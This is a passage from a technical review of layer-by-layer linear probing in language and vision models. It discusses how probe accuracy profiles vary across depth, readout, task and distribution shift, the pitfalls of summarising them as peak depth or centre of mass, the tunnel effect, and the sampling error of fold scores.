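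*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the analysis with a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, on four tasks and six datasets. The order was roughly the same, though the most informative layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model, and a closer look at part-of-speech tagging showed a less orderly pipeline. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) used a probe that takes into account token position, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. They found stronger regularities than the ones Tenney and colleagues had described, and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

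Some newer evidence that grammar comes before meaning doesn't depend on probe accuracy. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) describes a geometric structure in the vectors of BERT, Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that follows linguistic patterns from layer to layer. In BERT, the early-layer vectors it identifies influenced a grammatical task more than a task about meaning, and the late-layer vectors did the reverse. The causal tests cover only BERT, and the whole study was in English. BERT seems to have a real tendency to handle grammar before meaning, but this evidence is far from enough to establish a general law about what each layer does.

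When researchers train a separate probe on each layer, the profiles take more shapes than a pipeline would suggest:

| Shape | Usual reading |
|---|---|
| Rise, then plateau | The network builds the representation, then keeps it |
| Rise, then fall | The last layers specialise in predicting the next token |
| Flat near the ceiling | The network keeps the property readable throughout |
| Early peak, then decline | A surface property gives way to more abstract ones |
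| Several peaks | The network re-encodes the property along the way |

### Word identity fades, grammar stays readable

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), one version of which was titled *Echoes of BERT*, is the broadest recent test of BERT-era findings. It covers six languages and 25 models, from the original BERT to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes predict two properties of a word in a sentence, its lexeme (the dictionary word behind the form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). Tokenizers often split a word into several tokens, so the probes use residual stream activations from the last one.

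Probe accuracy for inflection is flat across layers. Linear probes are 90% to 100% accurate at practically every layer in English, and 80% to 90% accurate in Turkish, where words take many more endings. Accuracy for the lexeme peaks early and then declines. In English, it starts between 80% and 100% and falls with depth in every family of models, most steeply in BERT-like models and least in large models that generate text. In Turkish, it drops from 95% to 25%, averaged over models.

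Li and Subramani conclude that the encoding of the lexeme becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. If so, a nonlinear probe should keep its accuracy where the linear one loses it. But the accuracy of their nonlinear probe, an MLP with 64 hidden units, also fell with depth and was only slightly higher than the linear probe's at most depths. The comparison is imperfect because the MLP has to compress every activation into 64 numbers before choosing among a large number of lexemes, while the linear probe can use all the dimensions. The MLP therefore can't reproduce every linear probe, and a wider one might have recovered more. These results leave open whether deep layers still encode the lexeme in some nonlinear form.

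Selectivity is close to zero for the lexeme at all depths and between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection. The control task, like Hewitt and Liang's, gives each word form an arbitrary label. The lexeme is also very nearly a label attached to a word form, so a probe that can recognise "walked" can learn that it belongs to "walk" about as easily as that it belongs to class 17. Low selectivity for the lexeme was therefore to be expected. It supports Li and Subramani's view that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface form, but it can't show that a layer lacks lexical information. They also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections, and that rare words account for most of the errors, so some of the contrast between the two profiles may come from the lexeme task being harder.

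Accuracy also depends on which activations the probe receives. Lexeme accuracy in the middle layers is about 20% to 40% on the outputs of the attention heads alone, but 60% to 90% on the residual stream, which also carries what earlier blocks wrote. The curve also changes during training. In two models for which Li and Subramani had pretraining checkpoints, lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards, while probes could read inflection almost from the start.

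A flat profile near the ceiling can hide large changes. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations collapses in the middle layers and recovers only in the last few. Inflection accuracy barely registers this. Hai and Li, who probe for demographic attributes, have a formula that makes the problem plain. If the activations for two labels form normal clusters of the same shape, with centres $s$ standard deviations apart, the best possible AUROC is

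$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $s=4$ this is 0.998, and at $s=8$ it is within a hundred-millionth of 1. When every text contained an explicit marker such as "he" or "she", Hai and Li measured separations between about 8 and 40. Two layers at opposite ends of that range would look identical on an AUROC plot.

Probes in Hai and Li's study often do best at layer 1 or 2. This may reflect the study's design rather than bias entering the model early. Each text has a single marker word and the study averages activations over the text, so the embeddings already contain nearly all the information needed for probing. Later blocks add little to it and mix in a lot of unrelated variation.

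*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a separate linear probe at each layer to recover which token the model received. Unlike in studies of word identity that find a steady decline, accuracy starts high, drops around the middle layers, partly recovers, and falls again near the end. The middle drop occurs in the same layers where, in the paper's tests, wording most often sways the representations. The paper suggests that the model temporarily re-encodes the words in these layers, and warns against assuming that representations progress smoothly from words to meaning across layers.

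Li and Subramani's main plots average over groups of models and languages, which could smooth out a dip like this if it came at a different depth in each model. Averaging can also produce a shape that none of the individual curves has. Consider an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 28 blocks, that gives it short texts such as "An apple" and probes for 20 properties of 300 objects, for example whether each one is edible. With six folds, every accuracy comes from six test sets of 50 objects. There are 20 profiles, one for each property. If half of them peaked sharply at layer 6 and the other half at layer 20, their average would have two peaks, and a reader might conclude that the model processes object properties in two stages. Broader peaks would merge into a plateau. (Whether a small bump in any one of the curves is real is a separate matter, and with 300 objects it often won't be.)

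### Rise and plateau

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, report that probe accuracy rises across layers and then plateaus. Their probes predict a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning tasks into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The 1,128 questions, 188 per level, come from two educational collections that were already labeled. The probes are logistic regressions on the final token's activation, evaluated with six-fold cross-validation in four models of between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

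Accuracy is already well above chance (16.7%) in the earliest layers, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute to surface cues in the wording. It then climbs quickly. The first layer with at least 90% accuracy, which they call the onset, is layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 of 32 in both Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. After the onset, accuracy stays roughly level. They take the rise to show that blocks refine a representation of cognitive demand, and the plateau to show that the residual stream preserves it, so that later blocks don't have to compute it again.

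Much of the rise in probe accuracy over the first two to four layers could come from the wording of the exam questions. Questions that ask for a definition tend to use different verbs from questions that ask for a design, and attention could be copying those verbs to the final token. Most of the probe's errors confuse neighbouring levels, as one would expect if the model had some notion of the scale. But the probe also confuses "apply" with "create", which are not neighbours, and this suggests that wording matters. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's explanation is that both kinds of question often begin with an instruction. Their measurements start at layer 1, so the profile has no layer-0 baseline, although they do compare the probes with text-based classifiers and report that the models go beyond them.

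The probe could also use a question's source as a shortcut. One collection contains students' free-form queries in computer science courses, and the other contains multiple-choice questions. If some levels come mainly from one collection, a probe that detects the source will classify some questions correctly without detecting their level.

The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the differences between the models. A curve that reaches 89% at layer 4 and 90% at layer 11 has its onset at layer 11, even though nearly all of its rise is over by layer 4. The later layers may leave the information unchanged, as Raimondi and Gabbrielli think, or they may rewrite it in another form. The plateau fits both accounts because the researchers fit a new probe at every layer, and it will find the information either way.

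### Rise and fall, and how the readout moves the peak

Accuracy often falls towards the end of the network. The best-known evidence comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which uses the output of every layer as an embedding of a whole text and tests it on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, covering classification, clustering and reranking (sorting candidate texts by relevance). The models include BERT, the text generators Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text in sequence without attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer does better than the last one. The average gain is between 2% and 16% in absolute terms, and the best layer is often around the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already found gains of at least 2% on 32 tasks from the same benchmark.

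Skean and colleagues attribute the peak to a balance in the middle layers, which have discarded some of the noise in the input but kept what the tasks need. The last layer can become too specialised in the model's training objective. In models that generate text, they find that the token vectors within a prompt occupy fewer directions in the middle layers than in earlier or later ones, while BERT changes less across layers. The explanation is plausible for the fall at the end, since the last layer of a text-generating model only has to produce scores for the next token. But the benchmark doesn't measure quite what an accuracy profile does. Clustering and reranking compare texts by the distances between their vectors, without a trained probe that could pick out one useful direction. A layer can therefore score badly because large irrelevant variation dominates the distances, even though a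 linear probe would still read the property easily.

The best layer's advantage over the last layer varies a lot. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026; not the study of image transformers with the same main title) probes 25 mostly small text models on 13 datasets. Across 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset and set-up, the best layer beats the last by an average of 3 percentage points, and in almost a quarter of them the last layer is the best. Both this study and Skean and colleagues pick the best layer by its score, which by itself produces some advantage over any layer fixed in advance.

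Batra and colleagues' more important finding is that the layer where probe accuracy peaks depends on how researchers extract one vector from a text. When they average over all tokens, accuracy peaks in an early layer in 61.1% of runs. When they use the special token that BERT-like models place at the start of a text to summarise it, accuracy peaks in a late layer in 66.8% of runs. The effect is clearest in models trained to produce sentence embeddings, where accuracy peaks near the last layer if the probe uses the summary token or the last token, and early if it uses the average. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but attention has to move information into a single token before that token contains what the average contains from the start.

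The layer where accuracy peaks also depends on the task. When the task is classifying single texts, 42.2% of runs peak in the first third of the network. Accuracy at judging whether two sentences agree or how similar they are tends to peak in middle or late layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't peak at any consistent depth. Models that only generate text were tested only on multiple-choice questions, so these results are stronger evidence about BERT and its relatives. A claim that "semantic information lives in the middle layers" therefore needs to specify the task and the readout.

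Some patterns are more consistent across models than the depth at which accuracy peaks. Individual words are easiest to decode near the input in every model family that Li and Subramani tested, and inflection is easy to decode at almost every layer. The last layer is often not the best one, in models as different as BERT, Llama and Mamba. By contrast, the onset for Bloom's taxonomy falls at 6% of the depth in one model and 32% in another, even with the same questions, probes and readout.

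### Reducing a profile to one number

Researchers often compare many profiles by the peak depth or centre of mass of each. Peak depth is the number of the layer with the highest accuracy, usually divided by the number of the last layer so that it runs from 0 to 1. It summarises a curve with one sharp peak reasonably well, but on a plateau it depends on tiny differences in accuracy. If accuracy stays between 90% and 91% from layer 10 to layer 28, the peak may be at any of those layers, and it would be misleading to say that layer 23 "represents the property most".

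The centre of mass uses all the layers. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, define it as

$$\frac{\sum_l l\,a(l)}{\sum_l a(l)},$$

where $a(l)$ is the accuracy at layer $l$, and divide the result by the number of the last layer. It is an average layer number in which more accurate layers count for more. The trouble is that a layer at chance level still counts for a lot. With two labels, a useless layer has half the weight of a perfect one.

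Take a profile that rises in a straight line from 50% at the first layer to 100% at the last. Let $x$ be depth as a fraction of the network, and treat the layers as a continuum, so that accuracy is $0.5+0.5x$. The centre of mass is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 x(0.5+0.5x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 (0.5+0.5x)\,dx} = \frac{5/12}{3/4} \approx 0.56.$$

A profile that rises linearly from 50% to 100% has its centre at 5/9, and one that falls linearly from 100% to 50% has its centre at 4/9. Although the profiles are opposites, their centres are only 0.11 apart. Any two-label profile that stays between chance and 100% has a centre between 0.41 and 0.59. The centre reaches the upper limit when probe accuracy is at chance for the first 59% of the network's depth and perfect afterwards.

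Subtracting chance from every accuracy helps. The rising line becomes $0.5x$, and its centre moves to

$$\frac{\int_0^1 0.5x^2\,dx}{\int_0^1 0.5x\,dx} = \frac{1/6}{1/4} \approx 0.67.$$

| Two-label profile | Centre of mass | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rise from 50% to 100% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Straight fall from 100% to 50% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Flat at 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jump from 50% to 100% at one tenth of the depth | 0.52 | 0.55 |

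In the last row, both versions of the centre of mass fall near the middle of the network, even though the probe's accuracy is perfect from the first tenth onwards, because a long plateau pulls the centre towards its own midpoint. The formula for the expected layer, which Tenney and colleagues applied to their cumulative scores, would give 0.1 here, since it weights layers by improvement instead of accuracy. For the straight rise, where every layer adds the same amount, it would give 0.5. The same straight line therefore has a summary depth of 0.50, 0.56 or 0.67, depending on the formula. Subtracting chance makes the centre unreliable when accuracy is near chance throughout, because the calculation then divides one small, noisy number by another.

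Diera and Scherp probe Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B for the relation between two words. The second word is a synonym of the first, an antonym, a more general word ("dog" and "animal"), a more specific one ("dog" and "beagle"), or unrelated. There are 1,000 pairs of each type, and each pair appears in three short prompts, which makes 15,000 texts. They train logistic-regression probes on activations averaged over each text to tell the five types apart, and no word in the test set occurs in training.

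All the centres of mass are near 0.5, but a flat profile would also have its centre there, and these profiles are nearly flat. The centres are therefore weak evidence for Diera and Scherp's inference, which agrees with earlier work, that most of the signal is in the middle layers. For synonyms in Llama, accuracy averages 0.72 over all layers and peaks at 0.74. A straight climb from 0.70 at the first layer to 0.74 at the last would have a centre of 0.505, or 0.506 after subtracting chance accuracy of 0.20. For other relations and models, the peak is between 0.03 and 0.09 above the average, so accuracy does vary somewhat across layers, but the centre of mass is a poor way to detect that variation.

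The depths at which accuracy peaks don't help locate the relations either. The peaks come in no consistent order, and resampling the test examples gives wide confidence intervals for their depths. Diera and Scherp also conclude that there are no special "relation layers" and that the information is spread out, which fits the numbers better than a concentration in the middle layers does. The order of the relations by accuracy is more consistent across models than their order by peak depth. Antonyms are the easiest relation for the probe in all three models, and synonyms are the hardest in the two smaller ones. In Llama, synonyms and more general words have almost the same peak accuracy (0.74 and 0.75), but synonyms have a higher average across layers (0.72 against 0.66).

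## The analogy with image classifiers

Researchers first interpreted rising probe accuracy across layers as a sign that a network builds its representations gradually in work on image classifiers, which Alain and Bengio probed in 2016. That interpretation is natural for image classifiers because the probe predicts the same classes that the network learned to predict. Language models differ from these classifiers in ways that affect the shape of the accuracy curve, and later research has found that accuracy doesn't always rise steadily in image networks either.

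### Alain and Bengio's experiments

The smallest network Alain and Bengio probed classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and two fully connected layers, the second of which outputs a score for each of the ten digits. They placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step, and measured the probes' test error at the start and end of the network's training.

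Before training, with random weights, the error already fell from 8% to 2% over the layers. (Guessing would give about 90%.) The largest drop came at the first ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolution computes weighted sums of pixels, so a linear probe that follows it can't do anything that a linear probe on the pixels couldn't. The ReLU is the first nonlinear step, and some of the features it produces are useful, much as the product was in the exclusive-or example, even though nobody selected them. After training, the error fell at every step except for one small reversal. The trained curve alone doesn't show how much of that fall came from what the network had learned about digits, since random layers alone removed three quarters of the errors.

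ResNet-50 is a much larger classifier, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Each of its 16 blocks adds its output to its input, as a transformer block does. The activations are too large for a probe to use in full, so Alain and Bengio pooled each channel (one filter's output across the whole image) into a single number. The probes made these errors on validation images:

| Position of the probe | Channels | Share of images misclassified |
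|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error rises only once, by 0.01 between blocks 7 and 8. However, the number of channels grows with depth, so the later probes have more features to use. If Alain and Bengio pooled the pixels in the same way as the later layers, the first probe received only three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and an error of 0.99 is to be expected. The growing width explains little of the fall after that. The error falls by 0.63 from block 1 to block 16, and 0.53 of that happens between blocks with the same number of channels.

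Probe error also fell with depth, almost without interruption, in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, after two weeks of training. Some of its layers have hundreds of thousands of features, so each of the 17 probes used a random 1,000 features from its layer.

Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because the training objective doesn't require it. The training loss acts directly only on the last layer, whose output a linear classifier has to sort into the classes. They saw any linear separability in the earlier layers as a by-product. The loss therefore explains the low probe error at the end, but not the steady fall before it. A network could leave the class unreadable to a linear probe until the last few layers and still reach a low loss. In a ResNet, part of the explanation may be that each block only adds to its input, so neighbouring layers usually resemble each other.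 But this can't explain the steady fall in Inception v3, which has no residual connections, and Alain and Bengio thought the question deserved deeper investigation.

They also built a network in which probe accuracy didn't rise steadily from layer to layer. It had 128 fully connected layers, too many to train in the ordinary way, and a connection that let the input bypass the first half. The network learned to classify digits, but the probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half, so more layers don't guarantee higher probe accuracy.

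### Four differences from a language model

To read a language model's profile in the same way is to argue by analogy. Accuracy rises in both kinds of network, so the same process is supposed to lie behind both curves. The two cases differ in at least four respects:

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | The training target | Usually something else |
| What the first block receives | Pixels | Learned embeddings |
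| What the last layer is for | Scoring the classes | Scoring the next token |
| Evidence that simple features come first | Images of what filters respond to | Mostly probes |

Training pushes ResNet-50's last layer to separate the same classes that the probes predict, whereas it pushes a language model's last layer to separate possible next tokens. A statement's truth will be linearly readable only if this helps the model predict text, or by accident. Alain and Bengio point out that one can also fit probes for other labels, as most research on language models does, but their by-product explanation doesn't cover such labels. Some probes predict labels that are closer to the training target. For example, if a prompt ends just before the letter of a multiple-choice answer, that letter is the next token. Jalal-Kamali's probes, which predict whether the model will ask a clarifying question, are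 somewhere in between.

A probe on photographs starts with very low accuracy, but on MNIST a linear probe can correctly classify about 92% of the digits before the network has been trained, so the starting accuracy depends on the task. In a language model it is often high, as it was for plain sentiment in Leung's test, because embeddings, unlike pixels, are learned in training. When it is high, the blocks contribute less of the final accuracy.

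In an image classifier, the classes have to be linearly separable only at the last layer. A language model's last layer is used for next-token prediction instead, and Alain and Bengio's explanation does not predict the decline that Skean and colleagues found towards the end of such models.

Talk of a transformer building its representations often draws on a familiar picture of image classifiers, in which early layers detect edges, middle layers textures and late layers whole objects. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, credit a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus with the finding that convolutional networks progress from low-level patterns to high-level meaning. Zeiler and Fergus used feature visualisation, which displays the pattern a filter detects as an image. This method gives evidence about individual filters, whereas an accuracy profile gives evidence about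 one label. ResNet-50's errors could be the same whether block 3 detected edges or something that has no name. Testing the order with probes would require separate labels for edges, textures and objects, and a profile for each. Even then, probes might still detect edges in the last layers.

The structure of convolutional networks also leads them to detect small things first. A filter in an early layer covers only a small part of the image, so it can't respond to a whole lion. In a transformer, attention can draw on the entire image, or on all of the preceding text, from the first block. Ciernik and colleagues cite research in which the layers of vision transformers resemble one another more than those of convolutional networks do, although the concepts they encode still become more complex with depth.

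### The tunnel effect

Even in a classifier probed for its own classes, accuracy may stop rising long before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained MLPs, VGG networks (plain stacks of mostly convolutional layers) and ResNets on small images, including those in CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). They then looked for the first layer at which a probe reaches 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy.

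| Network | Layers | Training data | First layer at 95% | First layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The last 12 of VGG-19's 19 layers add almost nothing to probe accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they made the MLP deeper, the extractor still ended at about the fourth layer, and only the tunnel grew. But the boundary is much less definite for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where it moves by nine layers when the threshold rises from 95% to 98%.

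The representations keep changing inside the tunnel. In VGG-19, the activations for each class contract towards their centre, and the centres move apart. The activations come to vary appreciably in only about as many directions as there are classes. Probe accuracy barely reflects these changes, as with inflection in language models. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network's performance fell considerably. The final classifier evidently depends on those layers' computations, so a flat stretch in a profile doesn't mean that the layers do nothing.

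Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and probed them for ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of their experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell within it. One would expect this, because a network that only has to sort images into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, can discard whatever distinguishes a lion from a leopard. Probe accuracy in a single network can thus rise across layers for one set of labels and rise then fall for another. Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, and the drop came later.

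The definition of the boundary has drawn criticism. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) describes a network whose accuracy on unfamiliar data began falling at layer 9, while its accuracy on the original task kept rising and reached 95% of its final value at layer 14. The paper recommends defining the tunnel by accuracy on the unfamiliar data and measuring its strength partly by the correlation between the two accuracy curves. This makes the effect harder to locate from an ordinary profile, which shows only one of the curves.

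### Disagreement over vision transformers

Masarczyk and colleagues did not study any transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and treats the vectors as tokens, so it is more like a language model than ResNet-50 is. Three papers from 2025 differ on whether the last layer of a vision transformer is the best one to probe.

Skean and colleagues probed five models for the classes of ImageNet. In four of them, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. These were ViT, trained on labelled images; BEiT and MAE, trained to reconstruct hidden patches; and DINOv2, trained on altered versions of the same image. The fifth, AIM, was trained to predict the next patch, as a language model is trained to predict the next token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that this autoregressive training produces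 the peak in the middle, whether the data are words or images.

One autoregressive model is limited evidence for that conclusion, particularly since AIM differs from the other four in more than its objective. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) supports the conclusion by listing other autoregressive image and video models whose middle layers do best. But the same list includes networks trained to colour in images, which doesn't require predicting the image piece by piece. The peak may therefore be due more to a mismatch between the training task and the probed label than to autoregression.

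Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide another counterexample in *Perception Encoder*. They trained an image and video model to match pictures with text, which is not an autoregressive task. The model produced strong representations for tasks ranging from classification to depth estimation, but the best ones were in intermediate layers.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, studied distribution shift, where a network is used on data that differ from its training data. Their tests included images with added noise and handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label during training but not afterwards. When they trained the probes on plenty of shifted images, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the last layer on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points. In vision transformers, the differences on three datasets were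 +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points. They chose the best layer by its accuracy on the shifted data, which slightly favours the intermediate layers. The advantage of intermediate layers is therefore clear in ResNets, but these figures are weak evidence for it in transformers.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Skean and colleagues used ordinary photographs and object classes, which resemble what most of these models saw in training. The other two papers used a wider range of tasks or deliberately altered the images. All three papers' results could be correct, but they don't support a general rule about where a vision transformer's best layer is.

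### Depth, distribution shift and position within the block

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, examined the question on a much larger scale, with more than 144,000 probe evaluations. They tested nine language models and 15 vision models, the latter with 22 million to 7 billion parameters and on 18 image datasets. At every layer they probed eight points, including the output of the attention part, the normalisation steps that rescale vectors before each part, the values inside the MLP and the residual stream. They averaged the vectors over all patches or words and left out special summary tokens.

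Let $a(l,m)$ be the accuracy at point $m$ of layer $l$, and let $r$ stand for the residual stream after the block. The usual accuracy profile is $a(l,r)$. Odonnat and colleagues compare everything with the last layer's value, $a(L,r)$, and define two gains:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{l}\, a(l,r) - a(L,r), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{l,m}\, a(l,m) - a(L,r).$$

The joint gain can't be smaller than the other, since it is the best of a larger set. In a model with 24 blocks, it is the best of 192 test scores, so some of it is bound to be luck. (Odonnat and colleagues call these gains upper bounds for a related reason, that finding them requires access to the test results.)

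In the vision models, choosing the best layer of the residual stream recovered on average only 32% of the joint gain. The best point was most often inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear activation function. Probes there did best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for the residual stream. The greater width that vectors inside the MLP usually have does not seem to explain this, because probes on the equally wide vectors just before the activation function did slightly worse than probes on the residual stream. The improvement appeared at the nonlinear step, as it did at the first ReLU in the MNIST network.

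Whether probes do better inside the MLP or on the residual stream depends on the model. In the last layer of the smallest ViT, probes inside the MLP averaged 55.2%, against 61.8% for the residual stream. In the next larger ViT, they averaged 68.2%, against 66.0%. When a profile includes only one point per block, choosing a different point in the same network can change the profile's shape.

To study distribution shift, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast, at three levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the best depth moved towards earlier layers and the joint gain grew. This comparison is cleaner than one between datasets because the classes and underlying pictures stay the same.

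Their comparison between datasets supports the same conclusion. They rank the datasets by how badly probes on the last layer do, and find that the joint gain tends to be larger on the harder ones, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because there is little room for gain where the last layer already does well. On a dataset of flowers, the last layer of one model scores 99.7%, so other locations can add at most 0.3 points. The individual curves are stronger evidence. On Quickdraw, a dataset of rough line drawings, intermediate layers clearly beat the last layer in all four families of models, including DINOv2, for which Skean and colleagues had found a steady rise on ImageNet.

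One of the four families, AIMv2, is autoregressive, yet its gain from other probing locations was not unusually large. In the versions with 307 million parameters, the average joint gain was 1.8 points for AIMv2, 1.7 for DINOv3, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 4.4 for ViT. This is only weak evidence against Skean and colleagues' explanation, because AIMv2 has a separate decoder that predicts the patches and words. Odonnat and colleagues probed only the part that processes the image, and its last layer doesn't have to produce the prediction itself.

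*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), an earlier paper from the same project, probed a single vision transformer with 86 million parameters and identified distribution shift as the primary cause of the decline in the deeper layers. The larger study more cautiously describes its findings as observational, because the models also differ in architecture, training objective and data. That caution seems right for the comparisons between models. The corruption experiment, however, varies only the images, so it supports a causal role for shift, though not necessarily the main one.

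Ciernik and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by training an attention mechanism to combine all the layers of a vision transformer, rather than comparing layers one at a time. Across 20 datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 5.54 percentage points over standard linear probing. The mechanism put more weight on late layers for natural photographs and more on intermediate layers for specialised or structural images. Like the layer weights in Tenney and colleagues' study of BERT, these weights don't show how accurate each layer would be alone.

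The language models in Odonnat and colleagues' study had between 1 and 12 billion parameters and came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The tests were 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. Here the best location was usually in the middle, at about 70% of the depth in Qwen3 and about 50% in the other two. In all but one model, the best point was the normalised vector that the MLP receives as input, and the residual stream was never the best. These are average accuracies for four of the nine models, in per cent:

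| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised vector, 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Moving from the last layer to 60% of the depth changes the accuracy of the residual stream by about a point, and in the smallest Llama model for the worse. Switching to the normalised vector at the same depth adds between one and three points more. Yet the two vectors are very similar. In these models, normalisation turns a vector $h$ into

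$$g \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)},$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the square root of the average of its squared entries and $g$ is a fixed list of weights that multiply the entries one by one. Apart from the vector's overall length, and unless some weights are zero, no information is lost. The two points in the table also differ by the output of one MLP, which comes between them.

The improvement may therefore reflect the probing procedure more than anything the network has computed. Without normalisation, tokens with very long vectors dominate the average over a text. The procedure also trains each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per label and stops fitting after at most 100 steps, and both make the result sensitive to how the features are scaled. Odonnat and colleagues did not test these explanations. But if a change of scale can affect accuracy more than 40% of a network's depth does,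 a difference of a point or two between layers is poor evidence that the blocks in between have improved the representation.

### When an image classifier is a good guide

A smaller experiment by Odonnat and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on where the analogy holds. They probed every layer of the 86-million-parameter ViT, which had been trained on 14 million labelled images, before and after finetuning it on each of four datasets: flowers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with altered contrast, and CIFAR-10 with heavy speckle noise.

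Before finetuning, the last layer did well on the flowers and on clean CIFAR-10, but on the corrupted images accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. After finetuning, accuracy rose with depth through the final layers on all four datasets. The architecture and the probed labels were the same both times, so the change in how accuracy varied with depth must come from the additional training. Alain and Bengio's explanation predicts this pattern, because the last layer becomes the best place to read the probed classes once the loss trains it to separate them.

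However, finetuning both taught the network the probed labels and made it familiar with the corrupted images. Uselis and Oh's ResNets help to separate these effects. Those networks had learned the same classes that the probes predicted, but intermediate layers still did better than the last layer once the images changed. Learning the probed labels is therefore not enough to make the last layer the most accurate if the data aren't similar. It isn't strictly necessary either, since DINOv2 never trained on class labels and its probe accuracy on ImageNet still rises to the last layer. Its training presumably organises photographs in a way that happens to suit those classes.

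The analogy works best when a network has learned to predict the probed label and the test examples resemble its training data. A language model finetuned to classify film reviews and probed for the sentiment of similar reviews meets both conditions. Even then, the tunnel effect suggests that accuracy may level off well before the last layer.

Image classifiers give no reason to expect probe accuracy to rise steadily across layers for the 100 true and false statements of the running example. The model was never trained on the true/false labels, its last layer has to predict what follows the full stop, and short statements in a fixed format may be unlike most of its training text. If accuracy does rise, the resemblance to ResNet-50's curve is not further evidence that the model has built up a representation of truth.

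## How uncertain one layer's accuracy is when examples are few

At layer 12 of the running example, the probes scored between 65% and 85% on the five folds, and the profile plots the average, 75%. Even if the probes' accuracy on an endless supply of new statements were exactly 75%, the fold scores would still vary about this much, because each fold tests only 20 statements.

If a probe classifies each statement correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its accuracy on $m$ statements has a standard error of

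$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With $p = 0.75$, this is 9.7 percentage points for a fold of 20 and 4.3 points for all 100 statements. About four folds in five would have an accuracy between 65% and 85%. The scatter at layer 12 is therefore not evidence that some folds contain harder statements or that the probe is unstable.

### What fold spread measures

Fold spread depends heavily on how many folds the researcher chooses. These are the values to expect for 100 statements at 75% accuracy, in percentage points, if all the outcomes are independent:

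| Folds | Statements per fold | Fold spread | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 43.3 | 4.3 |

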